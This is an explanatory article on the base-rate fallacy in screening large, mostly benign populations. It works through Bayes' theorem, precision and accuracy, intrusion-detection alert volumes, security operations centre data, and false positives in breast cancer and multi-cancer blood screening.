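# The base-rate fallacy when screening many benign agents for a few hostile ones

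## Why can an accurate detector be wrong about most of the agents it flags?

The base-rate fallacy is the error of judging how likely something is to be present from a positive test or an alarm alone, without considering how common it was in the first place. Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, describes it as a tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the particular case, when a sound judgment would combine the two. She thinks it matters for judgments in clinics, courts and everyday social life. The error is worst in screening, where someone runs a detector over a large and mostly harmless population to find the few members that mean harm.

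Suppose a detector screens 10,000 agents, which may be people, firms, pieces of software or anything else that acts on its own account and deals with others. Ten are hostile, meaning that they intend or carry out harm to those they deal with, and the other 9,990 are benign. The detector is very good by ordinary standards, flagging 99% of the hostile agents and only 1% of the benign ones. It therefore flags nearly all ten hostile agents and about 100 benign ones. About ten of the roughly 110 flagged agents are hostile, so any one flagged agent has about a 9% chance of being hostile.

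Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. Benign agents outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, and a small fraction of a huge group can easily exceed nearly all of a tiny one. The exact figures are these (the fractions are averages over many such populations):

| | Hostile | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

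Different fields use different names for the rates that can be calculated from the table. The *base rate*, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of hostile cases among all cases screened, here 0.1%. The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity, recall or true positive rate, is the probability of an alarm when the case is hostile, which is 9.9 out of 10, or 99%. The *false positive rate* is the probability of an alarm when the case is benign, which is 99.9 out of 9,990, or 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, the specificity, which here is 99%. *Precision*, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 9.9 out of 109.8, or 9.0%. The *likelihood ratio* is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 99, which means a hostile agent is 99 times as likely as a benign one to set off the alarm.

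The detection rate uses only the hostile column of the table, and the false positive rate uses only the benign column, so adding more benign agents changes neither rate. Precision, the share of flagged agents that are hostile, uses the row of flagged agents, which includes both columns. Adding more benign agents lowers precision because the detector flags more of them by mistake.

A *false alarm* is an alarm on a benign case. The phrase "false alarm rate" can mislead because writers use it both for the probability that a benign case sets off the alarm (1% here) and for the share of alarms that are false (91% here). *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), by the computer-security researcher Axelsson, uses both meanings. It defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion, but a page later it refers to "a 50% false alarm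 rate of a total 100 alarms", which can only mean the share of alarms that are false.

### Bayes' theorem in two forms

The general rule behind the 9% is Bayes' theorem, after the British cleric Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject came out after his death. Write H for "this agent is hostile", A for "the detector raised an alarm", and P(H | A) for the probability of H given A. Then:

P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) / [P(H) × P(A | H) + P(not H) × P(A | not H)]

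The top line is the share of the population that is both hostile and flagged. The bottom line is the share that is flagged at all, hostile and benign together. With the numbers of the example:

P(H | A) = 0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.00099 / 0.01098 ≈ 0.090

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the theorem a mathematical triviality and explains why people rely on it so heavily. P(H | A), the probability that a flagged agent is hostile, is hard to observe directly. The theorem calculates it from probabilities that are often easier to get. A developer can estimate how often the detector flags hostile and benign agents by running it on a batch of each and counting the alarms. The developer can't get the base rate, P(H), from this trial, because it depends on how common hostile agents are where the detector will be used.

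The other form of the theorem uses odds, the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its opposite. Before the alarm, the odds that an agent is hostile are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio = (1/999) × 99 ≈ 0.099

Odds of 0.099 to 1 convert back to a probability of 0.099 / 1.099, which is 0.090, the same 9%. The odds form is much easier to calculate by hand, and unlike the probability form, it separates the effect of the population (prior odds of 1/999) from the effect of the detector (a likelihood ratio of 99). A likelihood ratio of 99 is high, but the prior odds against an agent being hostile are 999 to 1, so most flagged agents are still benign.

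Holding the detector fixed and changing only the population shows how much work the base rate does. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* treats precision in just this way, as a function of prevalence for a given sensitivity and specificity. For 10,000 agents, a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, it runs as follows:

| Base rate | Hostile agents flagged | Benign agents flagged | Precision |
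|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 99.99 | 1.0% |

From the 1% row down, the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all the agents are already benign, while the number of correct alarms falls tenfold with each row. Someone who tested the detector on equal numbers of hostile and benign agents would find 99 in 100 alarms correct, and might expect the same in a population where only 1 in 100 alarms is correct. The bottom row is the example Axelsson uses to explain the fallacy, a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has.

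The table assumes that the detector's two rates stay the same when the population changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges that features of a study or a population can shift them. The assumption is harmless for the arithmetic, but it needs checking for a real detector in a new setting.

### How low the false positive rate has to go

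Suppose somebody asks only that an alarm be as likely right as wrong. Correct alarms must then equal false ones:

base rate × detection rate = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

When hostile agents are rare, 1 minus the base rate is close enough to 1 to ignore. This gives a rule of thumb that for half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate must fall to about the base rate times the detection rate. In the example, that is 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.1%. The detector would have to flag one benign agent in 1,000 instead of one in 100, and even after this tenfold improvement, half its alarms would be false. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, there must be only one false alarm for every nine correct ones, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.011%, or one benign agent in about 9,000.

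Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% increases precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate while keeping detection at 99% increases it to 16.5%. A detector can even be more precise while catching fewer hostile agents. One that misses half of them but flags only 0.05% of the benign ones raises about five correct alarms and five false ones, a precision of about 50%, compared with 9% for the detector that catches 99%. But it lets about five hostile agents through, and whether that is acceptable depends on what they can do once inside.

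### Why "99% accurate" means so little here

Accuracy is the share of all agents, flagged or not, that a detector classifies correctly. The detector in the example is right about 9.9 hostile and 9,890.1 benign agents, or 9,900 of the 10,000, so it is 99% accurate. A detector that never flags anything is useless, but it is 99.9% accurate because it is right about all 9,990 benign agents and wrong only about the ten hostile ones.

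This is the accuracy paradox, which *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) describes. If most of the data belongs to one class, a classifier that assigns every case to that class has high accuracy, and a model with lower accuracy may predict better. Accuracy averages performance on hostile and benign cases in proportion to their numbers. Benign cases get 99.9% of the weight here, so accuracy is close to one minus the false positive rate.

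A real example of the paradox dates from the spring of 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for eighteen districts of the United States and reported success rates above 95%. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) pools the results of 2,803 forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado in 100 of them, and 28 of those came true. He predicted no tornado on another 23 occasions when one occurred. In total, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, without "any study of the meteorological record".

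Finley's forecasts were informative, although Gilbert had a point about the measure. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of all occasions and on 28% of those for which he forecast one. His detection rate was 55% (28 of 51) and his false positive rate was 2.6% (72 of 2,752), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. Yet his accuracy was lower than that of a rule that never forecasts a tornado.

That same year, as Murphy recounts, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score, the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Finley's forecasts score 0.52, and always predicting "no tornado" scores zero. But Peirce's score doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't measure what share of alarms will be false. The detector in the 10,000-agent example would score 0.98 out of 1, even though 91% of its alarms are false. The AUROC, a standard score in machine learning, doesn't depend on the base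 rate either. It is the probability that a detector scores a random hostile case above a random benign one. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 has a precision of only 0.076 when 2% of cases are attacks.

### The arithmetic and the fallacy

An operator who knows that only nine alarms in a hundred are correct has committed no fallacy, because that proportion is a fact about the detector and the population it screens. The fallacy is to see an alarm, recall that the detector catches 99% of hostile agents, and conclude that the flagged agent is 99% likely to be hostile. This confuses P(A | H), the probability that a hostile agent triggers an alarm, with P(H | A), the probability that a flagged agent is hostile.

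The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* explains that people mistake *incremental* evidence, how far a result moves a probability, for *total* evidence, where the probability ends up. Its example is Joe, a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. The result is strong incremental evidence because it raises the probability that he uses heroin more than sevenfold, but that probability is still only 22.7%, so he probably does not use it.

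Even teaching material can confuse how much a forecast changes the odds of an event with the odds that result. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on forecast verification from an Australian weather and climate research body, says the odds were roughly 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm. On the page's own figures, they were 28 to 72. The 45 is the odds of a tornado after Finley forecast one, divided by the odds after he forecast none.

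Even when most alarms are false, an alarm is still evidence that an agent is hostile, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it. In the 10,000-agent case, an alarm raises the probability of hostility from 0.1% to 9%. A flagged agent is probably benign, but it is 90 times as likely to be hostile as one drawn at random. Whether 9% is enough to act on depends on how much harm would come from acting against a benign agent or ignoring a hostile one.

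### When the detector stays silent

Most agents set off no alarm, which is evidence that they are benign. The negative likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* defines it as the false negative rate divided by the true negative rate, which in the example is 0.01 / 0.99, or 1/99. The absence of an alarm therefore divides the odds that an agent is hostile by 99, and the probability drops from 0.1% to about 0.001%, or one in 99,000.

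That is a large change as a ratio but only a tenth of a percentage point in absolute terms, because an agent drawn at random was already 99.9% likely to be benign before the detector examined it. Confidence that an unflagged agent is benign therefore comes mostly from the rarity of hostile agents. Axelsson notes that when computer intrusions are rare enough, the probability that no alarm means no intrusion stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate. The fact that unflagged agents are nearly always benign is therefore weak evidence that a detector works well. A detector that caught only half of the hostile agents would miss five of the ten, and an agent it didn't flag would still be 99.95% likely to be benign.

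## What did intrusion detection show about false alarms?

An intrusion detection system is software that reads a computer network's logs or traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Researchers had been building these systems for about twenty years by 1999. That year, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit their usefulness more than missed attacks do. His 2000 journal article added a comparison with real detectors. Both versions rest on one worked example, which security researchers still cite.

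### A small site with two intrusions a day

Axelsson imagines a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, an audit record being a log entry for one thing that a user or program did. He supposes two attempted intrusions a day. From an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in the logs of SunOS, a Unix system, he estimates that each one affects ten records. The base rate is then:

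(2 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

With D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = 0.00002 × D / (0.00002 × D + 0.99998 × F)

To turn this into a daily workload, he groups the records in tens, which makes 100,000 "events" a day, two of them intrusions. The table applies his formula to four false positive rates:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if D = 100% | Precision if D = 70% |
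|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one benign event in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are still false (Axelsson gives the precision as 66%). If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones. Axelsson thinks everyone will ignore the alarms at that rate.

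As in the 10,000-agent example, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Even a detector that catches every intrusion can raise only two correct alarms a day here, but it could raise up to 99,998 false ones. Axelsson therefore advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not with the number of benign events. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more audit data and he doubted that attacks would increase as quickly.

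The argument also needs a premise about how people respond to alarms. One security officer could easily check three alarms a day, even if one were false. But Axelsson believes that low precision would teach the officer to ignore alarms even when there was time to investigate every one. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. As he reads them, most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also cites a 1940s US Marine Corps manual for old burglars' advice to tackle electronic alarms during the working day, when the guards are used to false ones.

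### How close real detectors came

The 1999 paper expressed doubt that any kind of detector could catch at least half of the intrusions while keeping its false positive rate to 1 in 100,000. A year later, Axelsson compared published test results with a target of 70% detection at that false positive rate, and the findings were more mixed.

Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, did badly. The only results he found with a strong theoretical basis came from Helman and Liepins (1993), who tested two such detectors and claimed that one was close to optimal under the circumstances. All their false positive rates were at least ten times too high.

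Signature detectors look for activity that matches a prewritten description of a known attack. Lincoln Laboratory had tested several for DARPA, the US defence research agency, on a simulated network whose traffic imitated that of an Air Force base and a research institute. The best came close to Axelsson's target, but two others had false positive rates at least ten times higher. Two other methods also came close when Warrender and colleagues tested them on records of the requests that nine Unix programs made to the operating system, mostly on machines in ordinary use.

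Several of the systems had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times the target, and some of those also detected less than 70% of intrusions. Axelsson calculates that between one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would be correct at those rates, even though he used the most favorable figure wherever a source gave a range.

It makes sense that signatures did better, because an exact description of one attack seldom matches benign activity. But widening a signature to catch more variants of the attack also makes it match more benign activity. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the network rules that security teams use today, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increase analysts' workload. A narrow signature, on the other hand, misses more variants. In the DARPA tests, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the systems had not met before.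 Their false positive rates did not rise, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the benign traffic had stayed the same between training and testing. He couldn't check, because US export restrictions meant he couldn't get the data.

### What counts as one case?

Axelsson admits that his base rate is subjective, and the results for a very good detector depend heavily on it. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 50% of its alarms are real when there is one intrusion a day, and 95% are real when there are twenty. The base rate matters less for an ordinary detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, because the figures are then 1% and 17%, and most alarms are false either way.

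Axelsson also treats all intrusions as alike, each one brief. An intruder who uses a stolen password all afternoon might leave traces in 100 events. If a detector had only a 10% chance of flagging each event, independently of the others, it would flag at least one 99.997% of the time. The defender could therefore set a much stricter threshold and get fewer false alarms. Axelsson accepts that his model describes such an intruder less well than it describes a quick attack over the network.

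The assumption with the widest consequences is the choice of what to count. Suppose his site has 50 machines and 24 users, and each of the two daily intrusions involves a different user and lasts under an hour on one machine. The last column applies the detector from the 10,000-agent example, with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, to each unit:

| One case is | Cases a day | Hostile cases | Base rate | Precision |
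|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event (ten records) | 100,000 | 2 | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| One machine for one hour | 1,200 | 2 | 0.17% | 14% |
| One user for one day | 24 | 2 | 8.3% | 90% |

The site and the attacks are the same in every row, yet the base rate differs by a factor of more than 4,000. Counting by user doesn't solve Axelsson's problem, because a real detector's false positive rate also changes with the unit. Each user accounts for about 4,200 events a day. If a detector wrongly flags one benign event in 1,000, and the errors are independent, more than 98% of benign users will set off at least one false alarm each day. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, about 4% of them will, which is roughly one benign user a day alongside the two hostile ones. Precision is then 69%, close to the 67% that Axelsson's formula gives for events.

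Regrouping the same alarms into larger units therefore gains little by itself. A larger unit helps when false alarms cluster on a few users or machines, or when the detector uses the extra evidence in the unit, for instance by waiting for a second signal. A false positive rate also can't be interpreted without knowing its denominator. The DARPA results were based on an assumed 66,000 events a day, while Axelsson assumed 100,000. One false alarm a day is a rate of 1 in 66,000 on the DARPA count and 1 in 100,000 on his, so he had to rescale the DARPA figures before he could compare them with his own. The number of false alarms a day, reported alongside the number of real attacks, is much harder to distort this way.

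### Two tests of the argument from 2022

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, redid the calculation with network packets, the small units in which computers send data. He used a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour at about 871 bytes each. A recently published detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of its cases would produce about 442,700 false alarms an hour on that network. An analyst can examine about twelve alerts an hour, so the network would need 36,892 analysts on every shift and about 147,600 in all.

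Nobody employs that many security staff, and Erbacher concludes that detectors of this kind are far from usable. His calculation also shows that Axelsson's false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 is not a general standard. Applied to the same packets, that rate would still produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy 100 analysts at once.

The number of analysts depends heavily on whether alerts are counted by packet or by session, though. Erbacher's figure assumes that the detector judges each packet separately, at an error rate that another team measured on its own data, and that a person then looks at every flagged packet. It would make more sense to group a thousand suspicious packets from one connection into one alert. Erbacher grants that counting by session is less of a problem, and he cites a survey by the security company FireEye that found more ordinary alert volumes. In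 that survey, 37% of the executives who responded said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour, of which 52% were false. His figure is best read as an estimate of how many analysts would be needed if a research detector were run directly on raw traffic.

He also found that the confusion over the phrase "false alarm rate" went beyond the two meanings Axelsson mixed. Several papers misused it for the share of attacks missed. One review directly compared rates that different papers had calculated by different formulas.

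Attackers often misuse programs that come with the operating system, which is called living off the land, and the only trace may be the text of a command. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained models to recognise malicious commands to 16 Windows programs. Their average accuracy in testing was 99.4%. In a further trial, they detected all 83 malicious commands, some of which came from the training data, while Microsoft's Windows Defender detected eight. When Stamp ran the models on a live stream of commands from many computers, they raised far more false alarms than he had expected, which he attributed to the base-rate fallacy.

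His own test scores make that plausible. For one of the Windows programs, the model missed 5.2% of the malicious items and raised no false alarms, yet 2.6% of its answers were wrong, so about half the test items must have been malicious. With that mixture, his average scores correspond to a false positive rate of about 0.24%. At that rate, if one live command in 10,000 were malicious, only about 4% of alarms would be correct.

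But Stamp gives no count of the false alarms, so the base rate may not be the whole explanation. The models may also have made more mistakes on live commands than on test ones. In addition, they score each word of a command in context and classify the whole command by its highest-scoring word, so a long benign command has several chances to set off an alarm. Stamp advised that a detector like his should not send alerts straight to analysts, or should at least filter them first, for example through a list of approved commands.

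### Inside security operations centres

Large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that reviews alarms from many detection tools. (People in the trade call them alerts.) These centres rarely let outsiders see their data. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained four years of alerts from the centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. A team of nine was receiving between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. For the period from December 2020 to July 2022, the researchers sorted the alerts by cause:

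| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matched its rule but had a legitimate explanation. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off many of these alerts. Over 2.5 million were notices unrelated to attacks, mostly about logging failures.

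In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) treat the 0.01% in the first row as consistent with Axelsson's argument. The figure does seem to match his prediction, but it depends heavily on two choices. One is to count only successful attacks as true. People who try to break in and fail are also hostile, and if their attempts are counted, at least 27% of the alerts were correct. The centre left out failed attempts because an automatic system was already blocking them, so no analyst had to deal with them. The blocking system also made mistakes. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of staff had set up to test it.

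The other choice is to count alerts instead of attacks. Three attacks succeeded in the period, and one of them, on a database server, produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts they caused. Without that one attack, the share of alerts due to successful attacks would drop from about 77 in a million to about one in a million.

An average over the whole stream also hides how much better some rules are than others. On the day an insider was caught using the centre's machines to mine cryptocurrency, one alert out of 24,921 concerned him, and the analysts found him through it. After an earlier case, they had written new rules to catch mining. An alert from such a specific rule can be worth acting on even when nearly all the other alerts are noise.

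Besides producing false alarms, the centre's network alerts could not be used to detect four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from one centre, particularly one with an open research network that people log into from all over the world.

In a more recent study, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) collected the alerts from one detection tool on 44 servers at a company that runs business software for its customers. The tool produced 15,060 alerts in just under six days. Of these, 1,866 (12%) came from an attack that the researchers had simulated. The other 13,194, about 2,300 a day, were false.

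The 12% is weak evidence of how often real alerts are true, because the researchers supplied the attack. Across the eight collections of alerts in their study, the share of true alerts ranges from 0.5% to 98%, and the collection with 98% covers only 19 minutes around a simulated attack. Uetz and colleagues also cite reports, which they regard as anecdotal, from two working centres that began holding alerts back until the risk attached to a machine or user was high enough. One centre's share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%, and the other's share of false alerts fell from 78% to 48%. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) repeats a second-hand estimate that a typical large company's centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them false. Published shares of false alerts run from about half to nearly all, and they are hard to compare without knowing what each centre counts as an alert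 and as an attack.

### What analysts do about it

Too many false alarms eventually lower the share of real intrusions a site catches as well. Suppose the officer at Axelsson's site gets 102 alarms a day, two of them real, and has time to look into 20. If the officer picks them at random, the site will catch only about one in five intrusions, even though the detector flags them all. Yang and colleagues mention the data breach at the retailer Target, where the security team did not act on alerts that might have let it stop the attack in time.

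Ndichu and colleagues describe the shortcuts analysts use to choose among mostly worthless alerts. Analysts suppress whole categories, skim for alerts labelled severe, and rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. A careful attacker can exploit each of these habits. People in the field call the underlying condition alert fatigue. Their survey's evidence that alert fatigue worsens analysts' decisions is qualitative, drawn from interviews and practitioners' reports, so it doesn't answer Axelsson's question of what precision an operator will tolerate.

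Interviews also complicate his account of operators losing faith in a faulty device. Yang and colleagues cite one study in which 18 members of security centres complained about the volume of alerts but were not particularly worried about false positives. A later study of 20 members suggested why. Most of what they called false positives were benign triggers, where the tool had worked as designed and the organisation had a good reason to ignore the result. Benign triggers take up an analyst's time much as false alarms do, but they need a different remedy. A more accurate tool would still report an outdated program that the organisation has decided to keep, unless someone configured it to account for that decision.

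Maintainers usually deal with false alarms by writing exclusions, which instruct a rule not to fire in a particular circumstance. One widely shared rule flags programs that read the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, since attackers do this to steal passwords. Certain legitimate programs also set it off, so its maintainers exempted them by name. Each exemption removes a source of false alarms, but also a circumstance in which the rule could have caught an attacker. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 5.4 times for every time they withdrew one, and an estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran don't think the individual decisions were unreasonable. Someone has the job of adding an exclusion when false alarms appear,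 but no one has the job of checking later whether it is still needed.

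## What has mass screening of patients and employees shown?

Breast screening has much the same problem as intrusion detection. Clinics examine large numbers of women to find the few who have cancer, and most of their alarms are false. But follow-up tests can usually show which alarms were right. Employers who screen their staff for spies have no comparable tests, which affects both how much harm a false alarm does and what anyone can learn about the detector.

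### Mammograms and the tests that follow

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. When the radiologist reading it sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further examination. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, worked with colleagues to measure how well American radiologists do this. They collected 2.3 million screening examinations from 2011 to 2018 and used cancer registries to find out which women had a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. The table covers the 458,175 examinations that used tomosynthesis, a newer, three-dimensional form of mammography:

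| Stage | Examinations | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 458,175 | 3,018 | 0.7% |
| Recalled | 38,203 | 2,638 | 6.9% |
| Biopsy recommended | 7,546 | 2,429 | 32.2% |
| Biopsy performed | 6,490 | 2,303 | 35.5% |

The precision of a recall was therefore 6.9%. The detection rate was 87.4% and the false positive rate was 7.8%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 11. Ordinary digital mammography detected the same share of cancers, but it recalled 10.3% of women instead of 8.3%, and its precision was 5.2%.

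Clinics use a recall only to decide whom to examine more closely. If they treated every recalled woman for cancer, they would treat 13 or 14 healthy women for each one who had the disease. More imaging comes first, and after four-fifths of the recalls the radiologists did not recommend a biopsy. In a biopsy, a doctor removes a little tissue for a pathologist to examine, and doctors decide on treatment only after that. The mammogram narrows the cases to a group small enough for these slower and more invasive tests. Here it cut the number of cases by a factor of 12 and kept seven-eighths of the cancers.

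Follow-up tests can also be wrong. Besides the 380 cancers that the first reading missed, 209 recalls ended in a cancer diagnosis within the year although the follow-up imaging had led to no recorded recommendation for a biopsy. Precision also depends on what counts as cancer, as it did on what counted as an attack in the security centres. Of the 2,638 cancers found after a recall, 566 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Counting only invasive cancers would lower the precision of a recall to 5.4%.

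Radiologists do not try to make precision as high as possible. An expert panel had set the acceptable range for a radiologist's precision at 3% to 8%. The range has an upper limit presumably because a radiologist who recalls very few women may be missing cancers. More than a quarter of the radiologists whom Onega and colleagues assessed exceeded that limit. The researchers think the panel's ranges are probably out of date, because the technology has improved.

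Breast screening in England has much higher precision. According to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025), clinics referred 68,664 women for further checks in 2023–24 and found cancer in 16,677 of them, or 24%. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports that clinics screened 2.15 million women the following year, 10.3% more, and found 19,291 cancers. That increase implies that clinics screened about 1.95 million women in 2023–24 and referred about 3.5% of them for further checks.

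The base rate explains part of the difference from the United States. English clinics found about 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.8 per 1,000 American tomosynthesis examinations. The English programme screens women every three years, which gives cancers longer to develop between visits, and it invites few women in their forties, who made up over a fifth of the American group. But the recall rate matters more. If English clinics had recalled 8.3% of women and found the same cancers, their precision would have been about 10%. Recalling fewer women could mean missing more cancers, and the numbers of referrals and diagnoses can't show whether it does.

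Even specialists can confuse the cancer rate among women screened with the rate among women recalled. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of the field, gives American recall rates of 10–12% and reports that only about 0.5% of the women recalled have cancer. That 0.5% is roughly the share of all women screened who have a cancer found, and the share among those recalled is about ten times higher.

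### The chance of a false alarm over ten years

Women attend screening repeatedly, so a modest false positive rate per visit adds up. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) estimated this effect using almost three million mammograms from 903,495 American women aged 40 to 79, taken between 2005 and 2018. It counted a recall as a false positive if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis in the following year or before the next screen.

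The average woman in the data had only 3.3 examinations, so the researchers could not simply count how many had a false alarm in ten years. They estimated the chance of a first false positive at each round of screening, allowing for age, breast density and other factors, and then combined the rounds. They also allowed for women who would leave screening because they died or developed cancer. These were the results for women who had at least one false positive in ten years:

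| | Every year, tomosynthesis | Every year, digital | Every two years, tomosynthesis | Every two years, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 49.6% | 56.3% | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| Advice to return early for more imaging | 16.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| Biopsy recommendation | 11.2% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

About half of the women screened every year could therefore expect at least one false recall, and about one in nine could expect a recommendation for a biopsy that found no cancer. The true figures are probably higher, because the study left out each woman's first mammogram, which is more likely to give a false positive.

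A single annual tomosynthesis examination had a 6.8% chance of a false recall. If errors were independent, ten examinations would give a 50.5% chance of at least one, which is close to the observed 49.6%. If the same few women had accounted for most of the false recalls, far fewer women would have had one. The risk still varied with breast density. Among women in their forties having annual tomosynthesis, it was 31% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for those with extremely dense ones.

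Women who get a false positive may be anxious and distressed, though this can be temporary. They may also miss work and have to pay for extra tests, and a biopsy can cause pain, infection and scarring. If the radiologist advises a woman to return early, she typically waits about six months for the final result. But clinical trials have shown that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer. Ho and colleagues also cite research finding that annual and two-yearly screening have similar benefits for most women, although some at high risk may do better with annual screening. Most women can therefore avoid many false alarms, with little loss of benefit, by being screened every two years instead of every year.

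How a programme is organised also makes a large difference. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* cites a European estimate that 20% of women have a false positive over ten two-yearly screens. That is roughly half the false-positive risk in the American study, even though the screening lasts about 20 years, twice as long.

### One blood test for many cancers

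Newer screening tests look for signs of many cancers in a single blood sample. The best known is Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL. In PATHFINDER 2, a trial in adults aged 50 and over, investigators could compare 32,007 participants' test results with their health a year later. LabMedica's *Multi-Cancer Test Boosts Detection When Added to Standard Screening* reports that 287 of them tested positive and 173 of those had cancer, a precision of 60.3%.

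The false positive rate was about 0.4%, roughly one-twentieth of the rate for tomosynthesis. If errors were independent from year to year, about 3.5% of people without cancer would have at least one false positive in ten annual tests. An earlier trial of the same test had a false positive rate of 0.9% and a precision of 38%.

Galleri has a low false positive rate but misses many cancers. It detected 39.3% of the cancers that appeared within a year, which implies that participants had about 440 cancers and the test missed some 267 of them. Its detection rate was 69.8% for 12 types of cancer that cause two-thirds of American cancer deaths. A negative result is therefore a poor reason to skip other screening, and GRAIL tested Galleri as an addition to standard screening. Its main attraction is that it finds cancers people aren't usually screened for. Of the new cancers it detected, 71.3% were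 of kinds for which the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, makes no strong recommendation to screen.

A positive blood test is harder to follow up than a suspicious mammogram, because the cancer could be almost anywhere in the body. The test predicts where the cancer started, and ecancer's *MCED blood test demonstrates high specificity, strong predictive value* (2025) reported that this prediction was 91.7% accurate in the trial's first results. But 114 people tested positive and had no cancer diagnosis within a year. Their doctors found no tumour to biopsy, though some of these people may have had cancers that would only appear later. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to conference abstract on the PATHFINDER II trial*, the cancer geneticist Clare Turnbull welcomed the improvement in precision but called positive results with no detectable cancer "a big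 problem". She said false positives are easier to deal with when a test looks at a single part of the body.

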